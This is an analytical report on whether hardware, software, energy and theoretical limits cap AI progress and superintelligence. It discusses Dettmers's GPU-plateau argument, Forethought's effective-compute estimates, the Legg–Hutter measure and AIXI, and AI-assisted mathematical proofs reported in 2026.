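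His history is too simple, because companies were already spending exponentially more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, took 8 GPUs and 12 hours to train. Seven years later, Meta used about 16,000 GPUs for Llama 3.1 405B, and ran them for much longer. An end to GPU progress would make each further increase in training compute more expensive, but much of the growth so far has already come from higher spending.

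His argument about gains that can't be repeated is stronger. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think. Companies couldn't extend thinking time at that pace again without more and faster chips.

Like Chollet's argument about science, this one needs an extra premise, because a self-improving system also adds to the resources for its next improvement. Dettmers's premise is that little is left to improve. He thinks GPUs are nearly finished, the transformer is "close to physically optimal", and the software for running models needs only careful engineering. If he is right, a superintelligence could fill gaps in what people know how to do, but it couldn't advance the frontier.

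As he explains, transformers work well because they combine simple local calculation with a simple way of collecting distant information. That doesn't rule out a design ten times as efficient. The architecture is also only one part of the software. The yearly tripling of efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues describe happened while nearly every leading model was some kind of transformer.

His title also claims more than his argument about chips could establish. He counts a machine as AGI (artificial general intelligence) only if it can also do physical work, and he thinks much of that work isn't worth giving to robots. By that definition, a machine that outperformed every scientist but couldn't fold laundry would not be AGI, so it would not refute him.

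### Four-fifths of the arithmetic goes unused

Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's low-level GPU programming team, replied a week later. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he said that leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that chips answering users' questions often use less than 10%. Fu also calls today's models a lagging indicator, because companies trained them on older chips, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs were ready.

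At 20% utilisation, perfect programming would make training five times as efficient, and at 5% it would make answering 20 times as efficient. But Fu and Dettmers may be describing the same idle circuits. If those circuits are idle because their data hasn't arrived, their speed is of little use until engineers can move less data or move it faster. A fivefold gain is also another improvement that nobody can repeat. Fu's numbers are a good reason to doubt that progress will stop within two years, but they don't rule out its stopping a few years later.

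The two men debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast. According to the show notes for the episode, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both thought AI agents were already very useful to people who managed them well. Fu said they could help with GPU programs, which he called the "final boss" of programming. Better GPU programs would raise the 20%, so AI already helps to loosen one of the constraints on AI.

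### The forecast against 2026

One to two years from December 2025 is December 2026 to December 2027, so it is too early to judge the whole forecast, but parts of it can already be checked.

Taken literally, the claim about GPU prices looks false. Nvidia's V100, the leading AI chip of 2018, did 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second and cost about $10,000. The B200, from 2024, does about 2,250 trillion and costs roughly $35,000, so it does about five times as much arithmetic per dollar without using a shorter number format. Memory speed rose from 0.9 to 8 terabytes per second, which is about 2.5 times as much per dollar. So Dettmers was right that moving data improves more slowly than arithmetic, but neither had stopped improving. Nvidia specifies a memory speed of 22 terabytes per second for Rubin, its 2026 generation.

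The models have kept improving too. Dettmers thought Google's Gemini might be a sign of a plateau at about the time the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was beginning. If METR is right that faster growth in training computation didn't cause that acceleration, AI progress could continue even if scaling runs out, as Dettmers expects it will.

In September, Dettmers (2026) wrote in *dlab Open Source Week* that agents had cut his laboratory's research projects from a year to weeks or even days. His team told an agent to speed up the programs that run AI models on Macs and left it alone. The result was a 35-billion-weight model that stored each weight in 1.5 bits and produced 450 tokens a second.

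Going by its name, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B uses about 3 billion weights for each token. At 16 bits per weight, generating 450 tokens a second would require reading 2.7 terabytes a second from memory. At 1.5 bits, it would require about 0.25 terabytes a second. Dettmers also says that a model with 125 billion weights now runs on a desktop GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. At 1.5 bits per weight, the model would just fit, taking up 23.4 gigabytes.

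In December he had written that even a superintelligence couldn't improve such software by much, and in January that research on compressing models was hitting diminishing returns. He could answer that his agent was filling a gap, because engineers have spent less effort on Macs than on Nvidia's chips, and that 1.5-bit weights save memory more than arithmetic. In another of his experiments, an agent also filled a gap. In two hours it found a fresh problem in bioinformatics, improved on the best simple method and discovered faults in the data that researchers use for testing, but it didn't beat the best result overall. The laboratory reported these results itself, and an outside test might show weaker ones. Still, they suggest that there were far more useful gaps to fill than his earlier post implied.

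### How far can present chips go?

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* predicts that chips made from ordinary transistors will plateau between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second. It assumes that transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second, so chips at the plateau would be 1.5 to 15 times as fast.

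Forethought cites a different Epoch estimate, which leaves room for a 200-fold improvement within current technology. The two estimates are compatible because the smaller one measures speed per chip and the larger one measures operations per joule. Dettmers is referring to operations per dollar. Chips can stop getting faster but still use less electricity, or get cheaper once the cost of their factory has been recovered, so a plateau in one measure doesn't imply a plateau in the others.

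Linking more chips together brings back the problem of moving data. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, or about 2n/3 operations per number. Splitting the same matrices among more GPUs gives each GPU smaller blocks. With blocks a tenth as wide, a GPU does a tenth as much arithmetic for each number it receives. As the blocks keep shrinking, it eventually spends most of its time waiting for data.

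*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) simulated how data movement limits training runs, because a real experiment would take millions of GPUs. In three-month runs, efficiency began to fall seriously above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and runs above about 10³¹ FLOP weren't feasible. Training for longer would help, but Epoch notes that runs rarely last more than six months, since a model trained for longer would be out of date on release. Different model shapes, or larger batches of data between updates, could move the limits a long way. The limits apply to a single training run, so a company could still run many models at once.

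### Power, memory and fabrication

A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, at 10¹³ FLOP per joule, would use about 1.2 gigawatts for 100 days if its chips were never idle. At 20% utilisation, with idle circuits drawing full power, it would use almost 6 gigawatts, about the output of six large nuclear reactors. A company would struggle to find that much electricity in one place at short notice, but could easily pay for it. A $35,000 chip that draws a kilowatt uses less than $900 of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so even a large rise in the price of power would add little to the total cost. Ho and colleagues (2025), in an essay listed in Gwern Branwen's *‘AI hardware’ directory*, argued that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people think.

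Memory was scarcer going into 2026. SK Hynix, the leading maker of the stacked memory in AI chips, said in October 2025 that customers had already bought its whole output for the next year. Software can partly make up for a shortage. The same directory lists MegaTrain, a 2026 system that trains models with more than 100 billion weights at full precision on one GPU. At 32 bits each, the weights alone take up more than 400 gigabytes. A single GPU can't hold that much, so most of them have to be in slower memory at any given moment.

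The slowest constraint is fabrication. The programmer George Hotz, whose company Comma sells driver-assistance hardware, writes in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) that a chip takes three months to make and a cheap shipment from China takes three weeks by boat. Suppliers also send the wrong part, and chips warp in the oven. He says the speed of human thought usually isn't what delays this work, and a cleverer designer wouldn't shorten the shipping time. New factories take years to build, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

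### Forethought's 32 orders of magnitude

Forethought asks how far AI could go if none of these delays mattered. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in software. Cutting the operations needed for a result to a tenth counts the same as having ten times as many chips.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | 5 to learn as efficiently as a brain, then 4 to 10 more |
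| Chip technology | About 6, of which 2 with present methods | From 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule |
| More chips, with energy from Earth | About 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, and 3,000 times the energy |
| More chips, with energy from space | About 9 more | All the light the Sun gives off |

The total depends on which of these areas AI can improve. Better software alone gives 12 orders of magnitude, and better chip technology raises the total to 18. Adding chip production raises it to 23 with energy from Earth, or 32 with the Sun's whole output.

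For software, Forethought compares a person's lifetime of learning, at 10²⁴ FLOP, with training a hypothetical "GPT-6", at 10²⁹, which is five orders of magnitude more. ("GPT-6" here means a model of the size reached by extending the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which may differ from the model OpenAI later sold under that name.) Learning could also be more efficient than it is in human brains, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, evolution searched blindly, and brains have to fit in bodies and exchange ideas in words. Davidson and Houlden estimate that these factors add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

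The figure for chips assumes ten bit erasures per operation, so the Landauer limit of 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. That is 6.5 orders of magnitude above present chips, which Forethought rounds down to 6. If a reliable switch needs as much energy as Cannell thought, the gap shrinks by nearly two orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could allow further gains, though a commenter on *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* considered it very far from ready.

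AI chips use between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, so 100 times as much would be 10% to 30% of it. It is harder to see where 3,000 times the world's total energy use would come from. The world uses about 20 terawatts from all sources, and 3,000 times that is a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Solar panels that convert 20% of sunlight couldn't supply it even if they covered every ocean and there were no clouds. Multiplying only electricity use by 3,000 would require power equal to about 6% of that sunlight, which is physically possible but would still take panels over a large part of the Earth's surface.

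The last nine orders of magnitude require a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors surrounding the Sun. Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, wants forecasters to think harder about how to build one. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, even collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre would have a total mass of 2.8 × 10²³ kilograms, almost as much as Mercury.

Forethought calls this work a research note published for feedback, and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It deliberately leaves out human constraints such as regulation. It also says that diminishing returns could slow progress long before physical limits do, and that all the limits it estimates might be too low.

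### The software figure depends on one comparison

Nobody has published evidence of a training run near 10²⁹ FLOP. Estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, range from about 5 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the upper figure is among the largest for any named model. The table repeats the software calculation with those estimates, and then with other values for the computation in a human lifetime. Its results are simple arithmetic and do not come from Forethought. Forethought's lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP matches Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over about 30 years. Carlsmith's plausible range gives a lifetime figure between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP.

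| Training the model (FLOP) | Human lifetime (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude to match the brain | Software total | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 10²⁴ | 5 | 9 to 15 | 12 |
| 6 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ | 3.8 | 7.8 to 13.8 | 10.8 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 2.7 | 6.7 to 12.7 | 9.7 |
| 10²⁹ | 10²² | 7 | 11 to 17 | 14 |
| 10²⁹ | 10²⁶ | 3 | 7 to 13 | 10 |

The smaller training figures lower the total only if Grok 4 has learned as much as a person does in a lifetime. Otherwise a model of that size would need more training to catch up, and the gap would be larger. The method fails for weak models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so by this calculation it learned more efficiently than a human, which is absurd given how little it could do. The estimate of five orders of magnitude therefore depends on judging some model to be about as capable as a trained person, which is hard when the model can recall far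 more facts than anyone but makes mistakes a child wouldn't.

The 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain are even less certain, because nobody has seen anything learn that efficiently. But the exact total may not matter much for the next few years, because the tenfold speed-up in AI progress that Chan and colleagues' estimates imply would use up at most 3.6 orders of magnitude of software improvement. Every range in the table leaves room for that. If Dettmers is right that software is nearly optimal, though, all of these ranges are far too high.

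### Cost, speed and the final level

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "limit" for three different things. A limit on cost determines what people are willing to pay for, a limit on speed determines how soon it can happen, and a limit on the final level of intelligence holds no matter how much money or time people have.

| Constraint | What it limits | What could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
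| Price of chips | Cost | Cheaper manufacturing, or more revenue from AI |
| Time to make chips and build factories | Speed | Faster processes, or factories built in advance |
| Moving data during training | Size of a single run | Faster links, or different training methods |
| Transistors as small as atoms | Final level of present technology | A different kind of switch |
| Landauer limit | Final level of ordinary computing | Reversible computing |

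Dettmers argues mainly about cost, which could well stop scaling first. When Anthropic went public, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported serious concerns about whether Anthropic's revenue would ever cover its debts, and predicted that its bonds would get a junk rating. If lenders stop lending, the largest training runs will stop growing far below any level in Epoch's models. But a financial limit can move quickly. If AI earns more than it costs, companies can pay for the next tenfold increase in scale out of revenue, and a crash in chip prices would make computation cheaper for the remaining buyers.

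geohot's examples are about speed. A three-week voyage delays the first shipment, but a factory can send a ship every day, so the delay doesn't restrict how many chips eventually arrive. Slow cycles matter more when each generation of chips has to wait for the one before. Doubling efficiency every two years, chip designers would take 43 years to gain Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude. That would feel like a ceiling to a company planning its next model, though the final level would be the same as if it took five years.

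To show that the practical limits are close, Dettmers would need evidence that software stops improving when hardware does. The annual gain in software efficiency would have to fall sharply by the end of 2027 despite the same research effort, and models from the new clusters would have to be little better than their predecessors. If software efficiency keeps tripling each year while GPUs stagnate, his conclusion about AI will be wrong even though he was right about chips.

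Forethought's argument depends on a machine being able to learn as efficiently as people do. If a model could do a profession as well as an experienced human after 10²⁴ FLOP of training, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, that would show that the first five orders of magnitude are real. Showing that the rest are real would require a model that did the same with far less training compute.

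## Can a mind be more general than a human one?

Faster chips and better software could help machines think faster, remember more and learn from fewer examples, but those machines might still never understand anything that a patient human couldn't. The physicist David Deutsch takes this view because he thinks people can already explain anything that has an explanation. Other critics think neither people nor machines can have general intelligence. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter disagree with both views, and have defined a scale of generality on which humans could be a long way from the top.

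### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch makes his case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and it begins with computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other if it has a description of it. A phone can therefore run any program that a supercomputer can, as long as someone keeps adding memory. In 1985 Deutsch extended the idea to physics, arguing that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. Laid out in steps, the route from there to human minds is:

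1. Every mind is a physical system, so a universal computer can simulate it.
2. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any program by hand.
3. So a person can carry out every step of any mind's thinking.
4. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and no subject is closed to this method.
5. So a person with enough time and memory can understand anything that any mind can.

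If this is right, machines could exceed people only in speed and storage, and people could get more of both by using computers.

The first three steps are fairly safe. Genewein and colleagues describe the conjecture behind the first step as widely accepted, although the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate. But a person can carry out a program without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book and never learns a word of the language. Someone who worked through a superintelligent program by hand might similarly write down the right answer without knowing why it was right.

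Deutsch therefore needs the fourth step, which is a philosophical argument, not a theorem about computers: a part of reality closed to human explanation would be no different from a supernatural one. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks some subjects are mysterious in principle. But it doesn't apply to a subject whose shortest explanation is too long to read in a lifetime, because such a subject would involve nothing supernatural.

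Time is the larger problem. The writer Kevin Kelly points out in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that universal computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, and no real computer has either. A modern AI chip does about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person doing one operation per second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its work.

The gap can also widen as problems get larger, even when both designs are universal. To check whether a string reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with one tape has to keep moving from one end to the other, so the number of steps grows with the square of the length. A machine with two tapes can copy the string and compare the copies in a few passes. For a million symbols, it needs millions of steps rather than something like a trillion.

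Deutsch can answer that a person is free to use the better machine. That works for calculation, but if the machine also does the guessing and criticising, then it has the understanding and the person has to wait for a summary. Deutsch may be right about what people could eventually understand. But this report defines general intelligence as the ability to reach goals, and most goals have deadlines, so eventual understanding may come too late.

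### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Chollet, who argued that civilisation improves itself without exploding, also denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation problems in 1997. The theorem covers methods that search for the best value of an unknown function. If every possible function counts equally, all methods that never test the same point twice do equally well on average, including random search.

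To see why, suppose someone sees two coin flips and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences of three flips. Once the first two flips are known, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and one in tails. Every guessing rule, however clever, is right for one of those two, so it is right for exactly four of the eight.

In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but objects to counting all sequences equally. Someone who did so would see a thousand heads in a row and still give even odds on the next flip. The real world has patterns, and some predictors can learn more of them than others. He ranks four:

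| Predictor | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Repeating pattern HTTHTT… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives heads a 73% chance | Ideal from the first flip | Never learns | Never learns |
| Laplace's rule | Close after a couple of hundred flips | Learns it too | Settles on one-third heads |
| A human | Learns it roughly | Learns it roughly | Soon predicts every flip |
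| Solomonoff induction | Learns it | Learns it | Learns it, along with any pattern that a short program can produce |

After h heads and t tails, Laplace's rule gives the next coin flip a (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) chance of landing heads. After four heads and no tails, tails still has a one-in-six chance. Solomonoff induction uses every program that could have produced the flips so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can run it, but it shows that a predictor can be more general than a person. Both methods also do almost as well as possible on a fair coin, where there is nothing to learn.

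Chollet also thinks that humans, like octopuses, are intelligent only at being what they are, and he doubted that a newborn human brain could control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replied that humans have walked on the moon, which nothing in their evolution prepared them for, and that people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot. Nobody has tried the brain experiment, but the moon landings are hard to explain if human intelligence is as narrow as Chollet says.

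The theorem therefore rules out a mind that beats chance on every logically possible set of problems, but not one that beats people on every problem they are likely to meet. Yudkowsky's ranking doesn't show how much better a real machine could be, because nobody can build the only entry it places above humans.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The same dispute arose again in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He thinks people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems that are beyond them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which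 could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

LeCun replied that they mostly disagreed about vocabulary, then used a calculation to argue that people are ridiculously specialised. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, a yes-or-no judgement about a scene is a function from a million bits to one bit, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each stored in 32 bits, has at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) possible settings, so it can perform only a minute fraction of all possible visual tasks.

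The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every possible machine. Nearly all of those functions have no pattern, so storing one requires a list of about 10^301,030 answers. Lloyd estimated that all the matter in the universe could hold 10⁹⁰ bits. Even a computer made from the whole universe would be ridiculously specialised by this standard, so we can't use the calculation to determine whether anything could be more general than a human.

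LeCun's other argument, about efficiency, is better. He granted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything, but said that people are horribly inefficient at most computational problems. This is the same objection raised against Deutsch, and it suggests that a machine could do much better. Hassabis and LeCun seem to agree on nearly all the facts. Hassabis calls a system general if it could learn a very wide range of things, while LeCun reserves the word for a system that could do them all efficiently, and no such system can exist.

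### Many kinds of intelligence

Kelly thinks the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is far better at arithmetic than its owner. Zoologists can't rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly expects machines to be as different from people as an aeroplane is from a bird. He also says engineers can't optimise everything at once, so specialists will always outperform a mind that does everything.

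He is right that no single number captures all of this. But one system can still beat another on every dimension that matters, however those dimensions are weighted. Trade-offs prevent this only when both systems have the same resources. A phone is a compromise between many devices, yet a recent one outperforms the cameras, calculators and music players of 1995. Kelly wrote in 2017 that no single machine could outdo an average person at everything, physical or mental, but this describes existing machines and doesn't show that such a machine is impossible.

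Kelly also asks why human intelligence couldn't already be at the maximum. He says temperature, space and speed are all finite, so intelligence presumably is too. But a finite limit can be far above the human level. The speed of light, for example, is more than 20 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

In 2007 Legg and Hutter, who both later worked on the DeepMind paper about superintelligence, proposed a formal measure that puts any agent on one scale. An agent, π, takes actions in an environment, μ, and receives rewards. Its score is

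Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in a given environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. This weighting avoids the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies when all environments count equally.

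If there were only three worlds, with programs of one, two and three bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earned the full reward in the first world and nothing elsewhere would score 0.5. A generalist that earned 0.7 in each would score about 0.61. The measure rewards breadth, but an agent can't make up for failure in simple worlds by excelling in complicated ones.

AIXI is the agent that Hutter designed to get the highest score. At each moment it

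1. considers every program that fits what it has seen so far,
2. gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length,
3. works out which plan would earn the most reward on average across all those possible worlds, and
4. takes the first action of that plan, then repeats the process with what it has learned.

AIXI scores highest by definition, because it maximises the same average that the measure uses as its score. It won't do best in every individual world. An agent built for chess would beat AIXI in AIXI's first games, before it had learned the rules. Genewein and colleagues add that it would be unfair to compare AIXI with a trained language model unless AIXI had seen the same training data, because AIXI is a method of learning.

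Nobody can run AIXI, because some programs run forever without producing anything and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Limiting the programs' length and running time removes this obstacle, but trying them all would still take far too long. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters. Even at one operation per program, a chip doing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 40 million years to try them all, and every extra bit would double that time. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a much cruder approximation, which learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze.

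### Does the average mean anything?

Critics object that an agent could score well on an average over all computable worlds by mastering billions of strange environments, yet be of little use on Earth. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. One could count only tasks that interest people, but then many of the proofs about AIXI would no longer hold, and someone would have to choose the tasks.

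The weights are also less objective than they look, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In the example with three worlds, another language might give the third world the shortest program and the first the longest. The specialist in the first world would then drop from 0.5 to 0.125, and a specialist in the third would rise by the same amount. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that with a badly chosen language, AIXI can start out almost certain that any departure from some fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. It then never tries anything else, so it never discovers its mistake. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective unless there is some independent reason to prefer one language.

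AIXI also can't model itself correctly. It considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and since AIXI isn't computable, no such world contains AIXI. It therefore can't represent the fact that its own hardware is part of the world and could break. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about others like themselves.

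These are good reasons not to treat the score as a measurement of real machines. The scale is still useful against the claim that "greater generality" is meaningless, because it gives the phrase one exact meaning. But we can infer very little from the distance between a human and AIXI about how far a real machine could get, because AIXI's advantage comes from computation that no machine could perform.

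### Can each level create a higher one?

Chalmers's 2010 argument for an intelligence explosion does not assume that intelligence has a maximum. He uses "AI+" to mean a machine more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" to mean one far more intelligent still. His amplification premise is that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He supports it with Good's reasoning, adding the proportionality thesis to rule out ever-smaller gains in intelligence from one machine to the next.

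Chalmers also explains why people haven't started such a series, even though they have long produced intelligent beings by having children. Reproduction isn't what he calls an extendible method, because parents who get better at it don't have cleverer babies. Programming and machine learning are different, because improving the method tends to improve the result.

AIXI has the maximum Legg–Hutter score, so scores on this measure can't keep growing by a fixed proportion forever, but each machine could still design a better one. If the maximum is 1, an agent that scores 0.5 can't double its score twice, but each generation could halve the remaining distance, going from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and so on without ever passing 1. This doesn't rule out Chalmers's conclusion, which requires only enough steps to get far beyond humans, though he lists limits on possible intelligence among the things that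 could stop the series early.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, Hutter distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. He imagined a society of minds living inside a simulated world. If the computers running it become a thousand times faster, the minds and their surroundings speed up together, and the inhabitants notice only that the world outside has slowed down. People outside see frantic activity that they can't follow, but nobody inside has become more intelligent. Deutsch's argument allows only an explosion of speed. Hutter thought that more computation could also make minds more intelligent, and he took AIXI as a reason to think that intelligence has an upper bound.

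### Mathematics in 2026

If general intelligence were capped near the human level, AI should have stalled on problems that the best mathematicians couldn't solve. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which concerns where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how far the number of primes strays from the usual estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

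*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers found the proof valid. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one checker went through about 1.5 million definitions and theorems without finding an error. Rubinstein and Sutherland (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) both used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run their checks. The verdicts came from ordinary programs that follow fixed rules and that anyone can run again, so using Claude Code did not make the checks circular.

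Other results from the same autumn have had less independent checking:

| Claimed result | Announced | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| A fluid pushed by an outside force can reach infinite speed (Navier–Stokes equations) | OpenAI, 8 September | Lean proof published, but it doesn't match the written proof |
| The same with no outside force | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, using AI, 20 November | Impossible to complete at release, because a data file was missing |
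| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | OpenAI, 26 October | Accepted by five physicists whom OpenAI had chosen; written proof not released |
| The Kakeya conjecture, about rotating needles, holds in any number of dimensions | OpenAI, 26 October | Proof released for experts to study |

A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge discovered the mismatch in the first row, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes the missing file, which contains numbers needed for a key step. The Yang–Mills result covers only half of the official problem. Its proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a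 theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. In the same article, the physicist Edward Witten says he believes that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If so, the machine did more of a kind of work that people could already do.

A failure by one system is also weak evidence of a ceiling. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI started its model on six famous problems on 1 September, running up to 10,000 copies at once, and announced a solution to one. Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the other five, less than three months later.

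Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann proof by choosing the approach and steering Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. He says in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) that Claude then "far outpaced me", and admits that his summary of Claude's part may make no sense. By contrast, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. Many of those results hadn't been through the standard checks by mid-November.

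The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that proving theorems is the lesser part of mathematics. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of their solutions. His concepts changed the whole of algebra, while hardly anyone remembers Abel's proof. Klainerman sees no sign that AI can do what Galois did. He wrote this in October, before the Riemann proof, but what mathematicians know about that proof doesn't refute him. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres also cites, says that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The proof could be a huge recombination of existing ideas, or contain new ones that nobody has yet extracted from the code.

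Kelly's suggestion that humans may already be at the maximum now looks wrong for proving theorems, though a system that proves theorems better than people needn't be more general than they are. Deutsch's position is still tenable, because he never denied that machines could be faster or hold more in memory. He should expect people to understand the Riemann proof eventually. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says that no human fully understands it yet. Reading the proof's code at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take 16 years. Rubinstein has begun a shorter account for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft is 265 pages long and derives the hypothesis from 13 assumptions, none of which it proves in full.

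## What could no intelligence do, however great?

Hardly anyone claims that a superintelligence could do literally anything. The inventor Ray Kurzweil comes closest. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter about him, calls the machines he expects "nearly all-powerful". Yet Kurzweil's own forecast for 2045 is that people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, which is still a finite increase. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that Good and Vinge didn't predict unlimited intelligence either, and compares Vinge's "runaway" to a runaway train, which never reaches the speed of light but does escape its operators' control.

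A much more common view is that the limits exist but are too far above us to matter. Ho quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to need only a year or two to develop spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Her forecast already stays within that physical limit, so a list of impossible feats refutes it only if the list includes something the forecast requires.

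### Six kinds of limit

Genewein and colleagues say that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they list six kinds of limit. The table adds an example of each.

| Kind of limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The speed, energy use and memory of any computer | No signal outruns light |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough | A two-year study of ageing mice takes two years |
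| Physical manipulation | What anyone can build, and how quickly | A perfect design for a dam still needs concrete |
| Ignorance | Prediction and control with incomplete information | Next month's weather |
| Complexity | Problems that take too many steps | Guessing a long encryption key |
| Logic | Questions that no general procedure can answer | Whether any given program will ever stop |

They warn that these limits don't easily reveal whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

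Missing evidence limits any intelligence, however great. Kurzweil, for example, wants a future AI to re-create his father, who died in 1970, from 50 boxes of belongings, DNA from his grave and other people's memories. But many slightly different men could have left the same boxes and memories. If the evidence fits all of them equally well, greater intelligence can't determine which one was his father. The light that bounced off his father in 1970 carried more information, but it has been travelling away from Earth ever since, and nothing can catch up with it.

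### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose an error doubles every D days. A forecast that starts with an error e stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable maximum, E, which takes

T = D · log₂(E/e) days

If errors double in time D, measuring ten times more precisely extends a forecast by D · log₂10, or about 3.3 doubling times, however precise the measurements already were. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reports that large errors double in about a day in GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. At that rate, a tenfold improvement in precision adds 3.3 days to the forecast and a millionfold improvement adds 20.

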